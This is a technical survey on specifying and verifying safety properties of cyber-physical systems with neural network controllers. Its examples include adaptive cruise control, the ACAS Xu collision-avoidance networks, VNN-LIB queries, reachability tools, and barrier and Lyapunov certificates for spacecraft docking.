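# Specifying safety properties of cyber-physical systems with neural network components

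## Neural networks in physical systems and the form of a safety property

In a cyber-physical system, such as a car, aircraft, spacecraft or insulin pump, software senses and acts on a physical process. Engineers increasingly use a neural network for part of the software's work. A neural network is a mathematical function with many numerical parameters, fitted to data by training. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) mention cooling towers at CERN and advisory systems for pilots among the applications. They write that networks are appealing because they can learn complicated control strategies and still run fast enough to act in real time.

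Nobody can tell how a neural network will behave by reading its parameters. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, warn that even a slight disturbance of the input can produce a wrong and unexpected output, and call for formal guarantees on top of testing. Such a guarantee requires a definition of "safe" that is precise enough for a mathematician or a tool to check, and researchers disagree about which part of the system that definition should describe.

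### Cruise control as an example

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen speed and slows it when the car in front comes too close. It is one of twelve problems in the neural-network category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition in which research groups run their verification tools on shared examples. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) sets out the problem as follows.

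Two cars drive in line. Engineers call the physical process under control the plant, and here it is the motion of both cars. Position changes with speed, speed changes with acceleration, and the acceleration $a$ follows the commanded acceleration $a_c$ with a lag and a little air drag:

$$\dot a = -2a + 2a_c - 0.0001\,v^2$$

A neural network with five layers of 20 neurons each controls the rear car, called the ego car. The network's five inputs are the set speed of 30 m/s, the desired time gap of 1.4 s, the ego car's speed, the distance to the lead car and the difference between the two cars' speeds. Its output is the commanded acceleration. After a new command, a car gets about 63% of the way to the new acceleration in half a second. The software runs the network every 0.1 s, or 50 times in five seconds, and keeps the command constant between runs, which is called sample-and-hold. Each command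 changes the distances and speeds that the network receives next, so the plant, sensors, software and network form a closed loop.

The lead car starts 79 to 100 m ahead of the ego car, travelling at 32 to 32.2 m/s while the ego car travels at 30 to 30.2 m/s. The lead car then brakes, with a commanded acceleration of −2 m/s². For the next 5 s, the gap must stay at or above 10 m plus 1.4 s times the ego car's speed, which is 52 m at 30 m/s. This requirement is much stricter than avoiding a collision, which is how Sasaki and colleagues introduce it, since a car doing 30 m/s violates it even with 51 m of clear road ahead.

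The network in this benchmark is a controller that takes distances and speeds as input and outputs a command. Networks are also used for perception, where the input is a camera image or a radar return and the output is an estimate such as the distance to the car ahead. Perception networks are harder to specify. An engineer can state in metres and seconds what a controller should do, but nobody has a formula for the set of pixel arrays that show a car 60 m away. This mismatch between physical quantities and the numerical vectors that a network handles is the embedding gap. Controllers have a milder form of it. In another of the competition's problems, a cart on a spring, the software must subtract 10 from the network's output before passing it to the plant.

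### Properties, safety and liveness

A property is a precise statement that a system either satisfies or violates. A specification is the set of properties that engineers require, together with the assumptions under which they must hold. The cruise-control inequality is a property; the starting ranges and the lead car's braking command are assumptions. A usable specification for a real car would need many more properties, because a car parked 10 m behind another parked car satisfies the inequality forever.

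The standard definitions come from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They model a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. The program has the property if every run it can produce lies in the set. A safety property stipulates that some "bad thing" never happens, and what makes it a safety property is that the bad thing is beyond repair. Write $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of a run $\sigma$. Then $P$ is a safety property if, for every $\sigma$,

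$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \ge 0 \;\; \forall \beta : \; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

In words, every run that violates the property has a finite beginning that no continuation $\beta$ can turn into a satisfying run. A liveness property is one that no finite beginning rules out, because the required "good thing" may still happen. "The car eventually settles at its set speed" is a liveness property. With a deadline of 20 s, it becomes a safety property under this definition, because a run that misses the deadline cannot satisfy the property later. Usage is looser in robotics, where many authors use "safety" for things that must always hold and "reachability" for things that must happen, with or without a deadline. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The distinction matters in practice because the two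 kinds need different proofs, and a safety proof rests on an invariant, described below.

### Signal temporal logic

A car's speed is a quantity that varies continuously, and the requirement on it mentions seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004, is a language for such requirements. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, build its formulas from four constructions:

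$$\varphi ::= \mu(x) \ge 0 \;\mid\; \neg\varphi \;\mid\; \varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2 \;\mid\; \varphi_1\,U_I\,\varphi_2$$

Here $x$ is the signal, that is, the state of the system as a function of time, and $\mu$ turns a state into a number. The symbols $\neg$ and $\wedge$ stand for "not" and "and". The formula $\varphi_1\,U_I\,\varphi_2$ means that $\varphi_2$ comes true at some moment within the time interval $I$ and that $\varphi_1$ holds until then. Two abbreviations do most of the work in practice: $F_I\,\varphi$, "at some time in $I$", and $G_I\,\varphi$, "at all times in $I$". With $D$ for the gap and $v$ for the ego car's speed, the cruise-control requirement is

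$$G_{[0,5]}\,(D - 10 - 1.4\,v \ge 0)$$

The operators can be nested. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), which covers a sister category of the competition, uses a formula of the form $G(\ldots \Rightarrow F_{[0,2]}\,G_{[0,1]} \ldots)$ for a magnet levitated by a neural controller. Whenever the magnet is too far from its target position, a period of at least one second inside the tolerance must start within the next two seconds.

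STL also assigns each run a robustness value, which measures the margin by which the run satisfies or violates a formula. For a basic inequality, this value is $\mu(x(t))$. Negation flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, $F_I$ takes the greatest value over the interval, and $G_I$ takes the least. For cruise control, the robustness value is the minimum of the actual gap minus the required gap over the five seconds.

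Take a run in which the ego car starts 79 m behind a lead car doing 32 m/s and, whatever happens, holds its own speed at exactly 30 m/s. The plant's equations give these figures, to the nearest metre:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 79 | 81 | 80 | 78 | 74 | 68 |
| Required gap (m) | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Surplus (m) | 27 | 29 | 28 | 26 | 22 | 16 |

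The gap grows at first, because the lead car starts out faster, and then shrinks. The surplus is smallest at the end, so the robustness value is 16.

The survey *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018) states that the sign of a nonzero robustness value shows whether the run satisfies the formula. If it does, any other run that differs from it by less than the robustness value at every moment also satisfies the formula. The inequality here mixes distance and speed, so their errors have to be combined. An error of $e_D$ in the gap and $e_v$ in the speed can shift the surplus by as much as $e_D + 1.4\,e_v$, and this sum must stay below 16.

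### Horizons and invariants

In the run shown in the table, the ego car does not respond to the braking at all, yet it passes comfortably. Even from the least favourable start that the benchmark allows, a car that held its speed would finish the five seconds with a margin of almost 15 m. A proof of the benchmark's property therefore shows that the network does nothing harmful in those five seconds, but not that it brakes when it should. If the same run continues, the margin is about −2 m after seven seconds, and the cars collide after a little more than ten.

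$G_{[0,5]}$ is a guarantee with a bounded horizon. The unbounded guarantee $G_{[0,\infty)}$ covers all time, so following the system forward one step at a time cannot prove it. The usual way to prove it is to find an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. If the set contains every starting state and no unsafe state, the system is safe forever.

An invariant for cruise control has to be smaller than the set of all states in which the gap is large enough, because it must require a larger gap when the lead car is slower. The surplus changes at the rate $v_{lead} - v - 1.4\,a$, where $a$ is the ego car's acceleration. If the surplus is zero while the ego car is holding its speed and the lead car is slower, this rate is negative. Since the ego car's acceleration lags behind any command, no controller can then prevent the violation. Some methods instead look for a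 certificate, a function whose values prove that the system never reaches an unsafe state.

Unbounded guarantees exist for some systems with neural networks. Daggitt and colleagues study a car that a network steers through a crosswind. If the wind shifts by no more than 1 per unit of time and the sensor is off by no more than 0.25, the car never leaves the road.

### Proof, falsification and testing

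A test is one run, on the road or in simulation, and the cruise-control problem has infinitely many possible starts, so tests can't cover them all. Falsification is a kind of testing in which an algorithm searches for a run that violates the property. It usually looks for inputs that lower the robustness value, and it stops when the value drops below zero. Finding a violating run proves that the property fails, but finding none doesn't prove that it holds.

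To prove a property, many tools compute the reachable set, which contains all the states the system can enter from the given starting states. They usually cannot compute this set exactly, so they compute an over-estimate. If the over-estimate contains no unsafe states, no real run can reach one. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Practical tools combine the methods. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, first simulates random runs. Sasaki and colleagues report that when a run violates the property, CORA checks it again with reachable sets, because ordinary simulation is inexact. It attempts a proof only if it finds no violation. All four tools in the 2026 competition proved the cruise-control property.

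Bartocci and colleagues point out that checking a recorded run against an STL formula takes time proportional to the length of the recording, while proving that every run of a system satisfies the formula is undecidable even for simple classes of systems, meaning that no algorithm can settle all cases. They also argue that, because practically exact models exist for digital circuits but not for cars, "complete formal verification is impossible, if not meaningless" for cyber-physical systems. This is a fair warning, since the theorem concerns two differential equations that leave out factors such as tyres and hills. But simulation uses the same equations and covers fewer runs, so the objection applies to simulation at least as much as to proof, and only trials of the physical car avoid it.

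### Which layer should carry the property

Daggitt and colleagues write a cyber-physical system with a neural component as $W(S(N))$, where $N$ is the network, $S$ is the conventional software around it and $W$ is the world in which the software acts. In the benchmark, $N$ is the function from five numbers to one, $S$ runs it every 0.1 s and holds its output, and $W$ is the two cars. The requirement that matters, $\Phi$, applies to the whole system, so the goal is to prove $\Phi(W(S(N)))$. Even with such a proof, $N$ is a mathematical function, and the car runs code that computes it approximately. This mismatch between the verified network and the running code is the implementation gap.

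The layers call for different kinds of reasoning. An engineer can name the quantities in $W$ and $S$ and reason about them one at a time, but cannot do this with $N$, because nothing inside the network corresponds to "distance" or "braking". Tran and Xiang observe that people who verify a network by itself usually state properties of its outputs, while people who verify a control system state properties of the plant. "If the gap is under 60 m and closing, command no acceleration" is a statement about $N$. A tool can check it without a model of the cars, but the check does not show that the two cars stay apart. The engineer therefore has to decide on which layer to write the safety property.

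Some researchers write the safety property on the network alone, as a relation between inputs and outputs, because automatic solvers can check it in that form. Others write it on the whole moving system, because gaps and collisions exist only at that level, and verify the plant and network together. A contract combines elements of both approaches by specifying what the network must guarantee under stated assumptions about its inputs and surroundings, so that one proof can cover the network and another the rest of the system. Researchers who start from the environment reply that the value of any such proof depends on how accurately it describes the operating conditions, such as the roads, weather and speeds for which the system is designed. They want that description written down, including probabilities. Some researchers would leave the network unproved and enforce the property with a software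 guard that monitors the system as it runs and overrides the network when needed to prevent a violation.

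## Stating properties of the network alone

A proof about the network alone needs no model of the world, so it holds whatever the tyres, the hills or the driver in front do. Tools can also settle questions about the network, at least in principle. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the usual form of the property. For a network $f$ that turns $m$ numbers into $n$ numbers,

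$$\forall x \in \mathbb{R}^m : \; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x))$$

The precondition $P$ selects the inputs of interest, and the postcondition $Q$ is the condition their outputs must satisfy. Both are usually linear inequalities. Many networks consist of weighted sums and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. If we fix which of the two each ReLU does, the network becomes linear, and linear programming can check the property for that case. With $k$ ReLUs there are at most $2^k$ cases, so a tool that checks them all will eventually finish. There is no such guarantee for dynamical systems in general, because verifying their safety is undecidable.

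Verifying a property of a ReLU network can take a long time. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed violation quickly by running the network on it, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

### ACAS Xu

The best-known properties of this kind concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot of memory for certified avionics. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 networks totalling less than 3 MB, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

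Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes the five inputs listed in the table below. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak right, strong right, weak left and strong left. A weak turn is 1.5° per second and a strong one is 3° per second. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. Cordeiro and colleagues, who count nine, credit them to the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software. They call such properties domain-specific, because they depend on what the numbers mean. According to Property 3, if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". As intervals, with upper limits filled in from the networks' input ranges where the property sets none, the precondition is:

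| Input | Interval |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 ft |
| Direction of the intruder from the aircraft's own heading | −0.06 to 0.06 rad |
| Intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own | 3.10 to 3.14 rad |
| Own speed | 980 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder's speed | 960 to 1,200 ft/s |

The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applies.

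The intervals cover much less than the English sentence. Headings run from −π to π, so an intruder with a relative heading of −3.12 rad is also coming almost straight at the aircraft, but the property does not cover it. In the cases it does cover, the aircraft start at most 1,800 ft apart and approach each other at roughly 1,940 ft/s or more, so they meet or pass in under a second. A strong turn that began immediately would move the aircraft only about 22 ft sideways in that time. Property 3 rules out a plainly wrong output, but it can't keep the aircraft apart.

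Two of the other properties failed. Property 2 concerns a distant and much slower intruder, and requires that "clear of conflict" never receive the worst score. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The researchers then decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so the property was wrong. Property 8 requires that, after a "weak left" advisory and with a large vertical separation, the network either repeat "weak left" or advise "clear of conflict". The counterexample was an input on which the network's output differed from the original table, and the remedy was to retrain the network. A verifier can only show that a network violates a property, and an engineer has to work out which of them to change.

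### Searching for a counterexample

A verifier handles "for all inputs" by looking for an exception. It receives the negated property:

$$\exists x : \; P(x) \wedge \neg Q(f(x))$$

For Property 3, the verifier searches the five intervals for an input where the score of "clear of conflict" is less than or equal to each of the other four scores. If it finds one, it reports "satisfiable", and the property fails. If it proves that none exists, it reports "unsatisfiable", and the property holds. The terms are easy to misread because "satisfiable" is the bad result. Forgetting to negate the postcondition is a worse mistake, because the verifier then searches for an input that satisfies the property instead of one that violates it.

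*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field's yearly contest handles disputed answers. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input, and the organisers run the network on it. In previous contests, the input could miss the specification's bounds by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input has had to meet the bounds exactly. If the network's output misses the output bounds by no more than $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof. A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check, because there is no single input to try.

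### Robustness and equivalence

Intervals work for ACAS Xu because each input is a physical quantity with a name. For a network that reads camera images, engineers usually start from an example instead. Local robustness is the requirement that a small change to one particular input $\hat{x}$ changes the output only slightly:

$$\forall x : \; \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \lVert f(\hat{x}) - f(x) \rVert \le \delta$$

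For a classifier, the conclusion becomes that $x$ and $\hat{x}$ receive the same label. Cordeiro and colleagues call such properties geometric, since they depend on distances between vectors and not on what the vectors represent. Local equivalence belongs to the same family. It compares two networks, $f$ and $g$, on the same inputs:

$$\forall x : \; \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \lVert f(x) - g(x) \rVert \le \delta$$

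Engineers need this to check that a network's behaviour near $\hat{x}$ has not changed much after they retrain it or store its parameters with fewer digits.

A network can be robust and still be wrong. If it mistakes a lorry for open sky, robustness means that it makes the same mistake on every similar image. A network that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust. A robustness result for one input also does not carry over to others. Katz and colleagues tested an ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary inputs. At one, they found a different advisory within a distance of 0.05 and proved that there was none within 0.025. At another, they proved that the advisory stayed the same within 0.1.

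### Properties that compare several runs

To remove the dependence on a chosen example, one can require robustness everywhere. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, state global robustness as

$$\forall x, x' : \; \lVert x - x' \rVert \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(f(x)) = \mathrm{class}(f(x'))$$

This is a hyperproperty, a property that relates several runs of the system. Unlike a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, it cannot be violated by a single run.

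As stated, the requirement is too strong. If a network labels one input "car" and another "no car", then on any path between them made of steps shorter than $\varepsilon$, the label must change at some step, and the inputs before and after that step violate the requirement. If inputs can vary continuously, such a path always exists, so only a network that gives every input the same label can meet the requirement.

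Athavale and colleagues therefore apply the requirement only where the network is confident. The last layer of a classifier typically turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the confidence, $\mathrm{conf}$, is the largest of them. With a threshold $\kappa$, the property becomes

$$\forall x, x' : \; \lVert x - x' \rVert \le \varepsilon \,\wedge\, \mathrm{conf}(f(x)) > \kappa \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(f(x)) = \mathrm{class}(f(x'))$$

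Labels may now change at a boundary, as long as the network is unsure there. An ordinary verifier can check this using self-composition, which places two copies of the network side by side and treats them as one larger network with twice as many inputs. Experiments used networks of up to 50 neurons, trained on data about loans, incomes, law students and criminal reoffending. For the loan network, the verifier found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved the property above 0.75.

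These proofs call for caution for two reasons. First, the property covers fewer inputs as the threshold $\kappa$ rises, and a network that never reaches $\kappa$ satisfies it trivially. Second, the verifier cannot handle the probability layer directly, so the researchers replace it with an approximation made of straight segments. Its worst-case error is close to zero with two classes, but by their formula it is about a third with five classes and a half with ten.

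Properties that compare $k$ runs are called $k$-safety properties, and robustness is only one example. With the inputs and outputs of all $k$ runs available, the general form is

$$\forall x_1, \ldots, x_k : \; P(x_1, \ldots, x_k) \Rightarrow Q(x_1, \ldots, x_k, f(x_1), \ldots, f(x_k))$$

Monotonicity is a useful case with $k = 2$. For the cruise-control network, one could require that shortening the gap never increase the commanded acceleration when the other four inputs stay the same. An engineer can be confident in this rule without knowing the right acceleration for any particular gap.

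In *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022) designed a language called Nomos for writing such rules. One of their example rules is that if a simulated moon lander lands safely, it should also land safely when the ground is lower and it has more time. Because the engines behave randomly, they play the game from both starting positions with ten random seeds each and compare the number of safe landings. This takes 20 runs, so the rule is a 20-safety property. Their tool tests properties but does not prove them, and it found violations of both lander properties they wrote. However, one landing involves many calls to the network, with the simulator in between, so the rule is about the lander and its surroundings together.

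### VNN-LIB and its faults

Verifiers need properties in a form they can read, and the standard one is VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file contains constraints on inputs and outputs, and a separate file holds the network in ONNX, a common exchange format. Apart from an opening line with the version number, the negation of Property 3 looks like this in version 2.0, with the advisories numbered from 0 in the order given earlier:

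```
(declare-network acas
  (declare-input  X real [5])
  (declare-output Y real [5]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 1500.0) (<= X[0] 1800.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -0.06)  (<= X[1] 0.06)))
(assert (and (>= X[2] 3.10)   (<= X[2] 3.141592)))
(assert (and (>= X[3] 980.0)  (<= X[3] 1200.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[4] 960.0)  (<= X[4] 1200.0)))

(assert (and (<= Y[0] Y[1]) (<= Y[0] Y[2])
             (<= Y[0] Y[3]) (<= Y[0] Y[4])))
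```

Cordeiro and colleagues criticize version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, which had only the assertions, on four grounds. First, a query can refer to only one network, so it cannot directly express equivalence or hyperproperties. Users worked around this by merging several networks into one file, but then the file they verified was not the one that ran. Second, queries are long. A robustness property that takes one line of mathematics takes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for a network with 792 inputs, because each input needs its own bounds. Third, version 1.0 has no formal semantics, so nobody can prove that a tool interprets a query correctly. ONNX has no formal semantics either, and its documentation describes the convolution operator, a basic part of image networks, in one sentence with no formula. Fourth, a query cannot refer to a dataset, although robustness properties usually concern thousands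 of stored examples.

A higher-level language can shorten specifications and apply them to whole datasets. The verification platform CAISAR, some of whose developers also wrote the complaint, has a language derived from WhyML, a language for program verification. In one example, the user names a network file and a dataset file, defines "robust" once, and applies the definition to every image in the dataset with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. CAISAR can compile such a specification into VNN-LIB for many solvers, and the specification may involve several networks. The language's types do not include vector sizes, so it cannot detect a dimension mismatch before the check runs. Vehicle, a language with similar aims, includes them in its types.

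Addressing the other two complaints required a new standard. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the language a formal grammar, a type system and a semantics, all written in the proof assistant Agda. A query can now declare several networks and constrain values inside them. It can mark one network as "equal-to" another, which self-composition needs, or as "isomorphic-to" another, meaning the same structure with different parameters, which suits checking equivalence after retraining. The type "real" in the query above explicitly allows the solver to calculate with exact real numbers, even though the running network rounds.

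Version 2.0 leaves some features to languages like CAISAR's. Each constraint still applies to a single number, so image queries remain long. It has no link to datasets, and the user must still negate the property. Its semantics also depends on a precise definition of ONNX. A working group began writing one in 2024 but has not announced a release date. Even so, adoption has been quick. Ladner and colleagues report that all 24 benchmarks in the 2026 contest's regular track came with a version 2.0 specification. Four other benchmarks were available only in version 2.0, including a monotonicity benchmark built on ACAS Xu.

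### Inputs far from the data

Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "data manifold" for the set of inputs that a network will actually receive. They argue that a specification should cover only this set, since there is no reason to require any particular behaviour elsewhere. Nobody has a formula for the data manifold, so people approximate it with the union of small regions around the training examples. Robustness properties cover only those regions.

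This union is tiny. The images in CAISAR's example are handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. A region with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is at most 0.02 wide in each of 784 dimensions, so it fills at most $0.02^{784}$, or about $10^{-1332}$, of the space of possible images. The regions around a hundred million examples would together fill at most about $10^{-1324}$. This figure by itself proves little, because most of the remaining space is noise that no camera would record. But realistic images lie outside the regions too. If a white stroke moves one pixel to the left, pixels along its edges change between black and white, which is a hundred times the permitted change. A proof of robustness around the original image therefore does not apply to the shifted one.

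For that reason, Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, propose measuring similarity between scenes instead of pixels. Let $s$ describe a scene, for example by the positions of cars and pedestrians, and let $R(s)$ be the image that the scene produces. Semantic robustness is then

$$\forall s, s' : \; s \approx s' \;\Rightarrow\; f(R(s)) \approx f(R(s'))$$

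This covers the shifted stroke and is much closer to what an engineer wants from a perception network. But it needs $R$, a model of how the world produces images, and properties of the network alone were attractive mainly because they need no such model.

Seshia and colleagues also point out that how much a misclassification matters depends on its effect on the whole system. Domain-specific properties leave out this effect too, even though they hold for every input in their intervals, including inputs far from any training data. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that aircraft following the networks' advice avoid collisions, and later closed-loop analysis found encounters in which they do not.

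## Stating properties of the whole system in motion

The requirement "keep at least two metres from everything" is easy to write down because it concerns positions, whereas nobody can define a pedestrian as a set of pixel arrays. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) concludes that a formal specification of the learned component may be unnecessary. It proposes that engineers instead specify the behaviour of the entire system, or at least of a precisely describable subsystem that contains the component. Its example is a car that must keep a minimum distance from any object while moving. This property does not mention a neural network and would stay the same if hand-written rules replaced the network.

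Proving such a property requires a model of the environment. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes the claim as $E, M \models P$, meaning that the system $M$ satisfies the property $P$ in the environment $E$. This restates the goal $\Phi(W(S(N)))$, with $E$ in place of the world $W$.

Safety properties are easier to state for the whole system, but not always easier to prove. For a perception network, the environment model must include the same link from scene to image, $R$, that semantic robustness requires. *VERIFAI* (2019) presents a toolkit for analysing such systems and examines perception networks in a simulated closed loop, where a renderer or simulator can supply the images. Controllers that take distances and speeds as inputs do not need $R$, and the proofs described below all concern controllers.

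### Reachability

The most direct way to prove a property of a closed loop is to follow all its possible runs at once. For a controller that runs at fixed intervals, the procedure is:

1. Take a set of states that contains every state possible at the start of a control period. In the first period, these are the starting ranges from the specification.
2. Work out which inputs the network can receive from these states, and compute bounds on its outputs.
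3. Hold each of these outputs constant for one period, and enclose every motion of the plant that can result. The enclosure must cover all the moments within the period, not just its end.
4. Compare the enclosure with the unsafe set. If they overlap, the result is inconclusive.
5. Take the states possible at the end of the period as the new starting set, and return to step 2.

The cruise-control problem takes 50 rounds.

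*POLAR-Express* (2023), a paper on a reachability tool, notes that no algorithm can compute exact reachable sets for all nonlinear systems. The analysis therefore over-estimates the reachable set in each round and starts the next round from that over-estimate.

For example, let the state be a single number $x$ that starts between −1 and 1. In each period, the network computes the command $u = -0.5x$ and the plant adds $u$ to $x$, so every run halves its distance from zero. Suppose a tool records only that $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and that $u$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. It does not record that $u$ is negative whenever $x$ is positive, so it must allow for $x = 1$ together with $u = 0.5$. Its estimate of $x$ after one period is −1.5 to 1.5, and this range widens by half in every later period.

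A tool can avoid this problem by bounding the network with a formula instead of an interval. If it records that $u = -0.5x + e$, with an error $e$ of at most 0.01, it keeps track of how the command depends on the state. The table gives the largest possible distance from zero under each method.

| Periods elapsed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Estimate from intervals | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 57.7 |
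| Estimate from a formula with an error term | 1 | 0.51 | 0.265 | 0.021 |

Practical tools use versions of the second method. CROWN-Reach, one of the four tools in the 2026 competition, bounds the network's output by linear functions of its input. It combines these bounds with Taylor models of the plant, which are polynomials with an interval for the remaining error. Some error remains, and it grows again in a plant that amplifies small differences. Enclosing a tilted or curved set in a simpler shape adds more error, because the simpler shape includes states that no run can enter.

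Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, criticise existing methods for errors that build up over time. Their own method relies on a proof that the closed loop is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in the starting state changes the outcome by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Simulations from selected starting states therefore bound the outcomes from all the states in between. The paper demonstrates the method on a cruise-control model.

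Splitting the starting set also helps, since smaller sets permit tighter bounds. Sasaki and colleagues report that CROWN-Reach proved a property of a quadrotor by dividing its starting set into 1,024 pieces. Each additional dimension that the tool splits multiplies the number of pieces. The way engineers train the network also affects how many pieces the tool needs. For a robot that must steer around an obstacle, CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces with an ordinarily trained controller, but only 25 with one trained on sets of states instead of single states.

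The tools still fail on spacecraft docking. In the competition's version, a network steers a spacecraft towards another one, and for 40 s its speed must not exceed 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s for every metre of distance. CORA's simulations look stable, but its reachable set "explodes over time". JuliaReach also failed. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit, but the starting ranges seem to contribute. In the worst case, the spacecraft starts 99 m away at 0.396 m/s, where the limit is 0.403 m/s, so an over-estimate can grow very little before it exceeds the limit. JuliaReach succeeded once its developers halved the range of starting velocities, which reduced the greatest starting speed to 0.198 m/s, a speed the limit allows at any distance.

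### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

Reachability analysis covers a fixed number of periods. A proof can cover all time by using a certificate, which reduces the problem from working out where the system goes to showing what happens at a single moment.

The kind that proves safety is a barrier certificate. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, define it for a closed loop $\dot x = f(x)$, where $f$ already includes the network. A barrier certificate is a differentiable function $B$ that turns each state into a number and meets three conditions:

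$$
\begin{aligned}
&B(x) \le 0 && \text{for every starting state } x\\
&B(x) > 0 && \text{for every unsafe state } x\\
&\nabla B(x)^{T} f(x) < 0 && \text{for every state } x \text{ with } B(x) = 0
\end{aligned}
$$

The expression in the last condition is the rate at which $B$ changes as the system moves. A run starts with $B$ at or below zero, and to become unsafe it would have to raise $B$ above zero. Since $B$ changes continuously, it would have to pass through zero first. But $B$ is always falling at zero, so it cannot rise above zero, however long the run lasts. The states with $B(x) \le 0$ therefore form an invariant. None of the three conditions involves time, so a solver can check them without following any runs.

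Tuncali and colleagues described their work as the first attempt to verify closed-loop models of this kind. Their network steers a car that moves at constant speed along a straight path. The state consists of the car's distance from the path and the angle between its heading and the path. The car starts within 1 unit of the path and 11° of its direction, and it must never stray more than 5 units from the path or turn almost perpendicular to it.

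They found $B$ by simulating some runs and using linear programming to fit a quadratic function that decreases along all of them. A solver called dReal then searched for a state where the function fails to decrease. When it found one, they simulated a run from that state, added the run to the collection and fitted the function again. Once no such state remained, they looked for an ellipse on which the function is constant and which encloses all the starting states and no unsafe ones. This worked for networks with 10 to 1,000 neurons. The problem is easy in other respects, because the road is straight, the speed is constant and the state has only two variables.

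A barrier certificate proves that a system never enters an unsafe state, but it doesn't prove progress, since even a car that never moves can have one. Lyapunov functions, which date from the 1890s, prove that a system moves toward its target. Such a function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases as the system moves, like the energy of a pendulum with friction.

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combine the two ideas for "reach-while-avoid" tasks, in which the system must reach a goal without passing through an unsafe state. They treat time as a sequence of steps. With $x'$ for the state one step after $x$, and constants $\alpha > \beta$ and $\varepsilon > 0$, their certificate $V$ must satisfy

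$$
\begin{aligned}
&V(x) \le \beta && \text{for every starting state } x\\
&V(x) - V(x') \ge \varepsilon && \text{for every } x \text{ outside the goal with } V(x) \le \beta\\
&V(x) \ge \alpha && \text{for every unsafe state } x
\end{aligned}
$$

A run starts with $V$ at $\beta$ or less, and $V$ falls at every step until the run reaches the goal. $V$ therefore never reaches $\alpha$ during this time, so the run meets no unsafe state before reaching the goal. If $V$ also has a lower bound $m$, it cannot keep falling by $\varepsilon$ forever, so the run reaches the goal after at most about $(\beta - m)/\varepsilon$ steps. The conditions do not constrain what happens afterwards.

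### Certifying a docking controller

Mandal and colleagues applied this to a 12 kg spacecraft whose thrusters produce up to 1 N in each of two directions. The goal is a square with 0.7 m sides around the other spacecraft. The speed limit is the one from the competition.

In simulation, docking was much easier to learn than docking safely. Networks of several sizes were trained, and each was run 4,000 times from random positions up to 10 m away in each direction. A network with two layers of 32 neurons docked every time but was safe in only 5% of the runs. A network with two layers of 64 neurons was safe in all runs, and one with two layers of 200 was safe in 92%.

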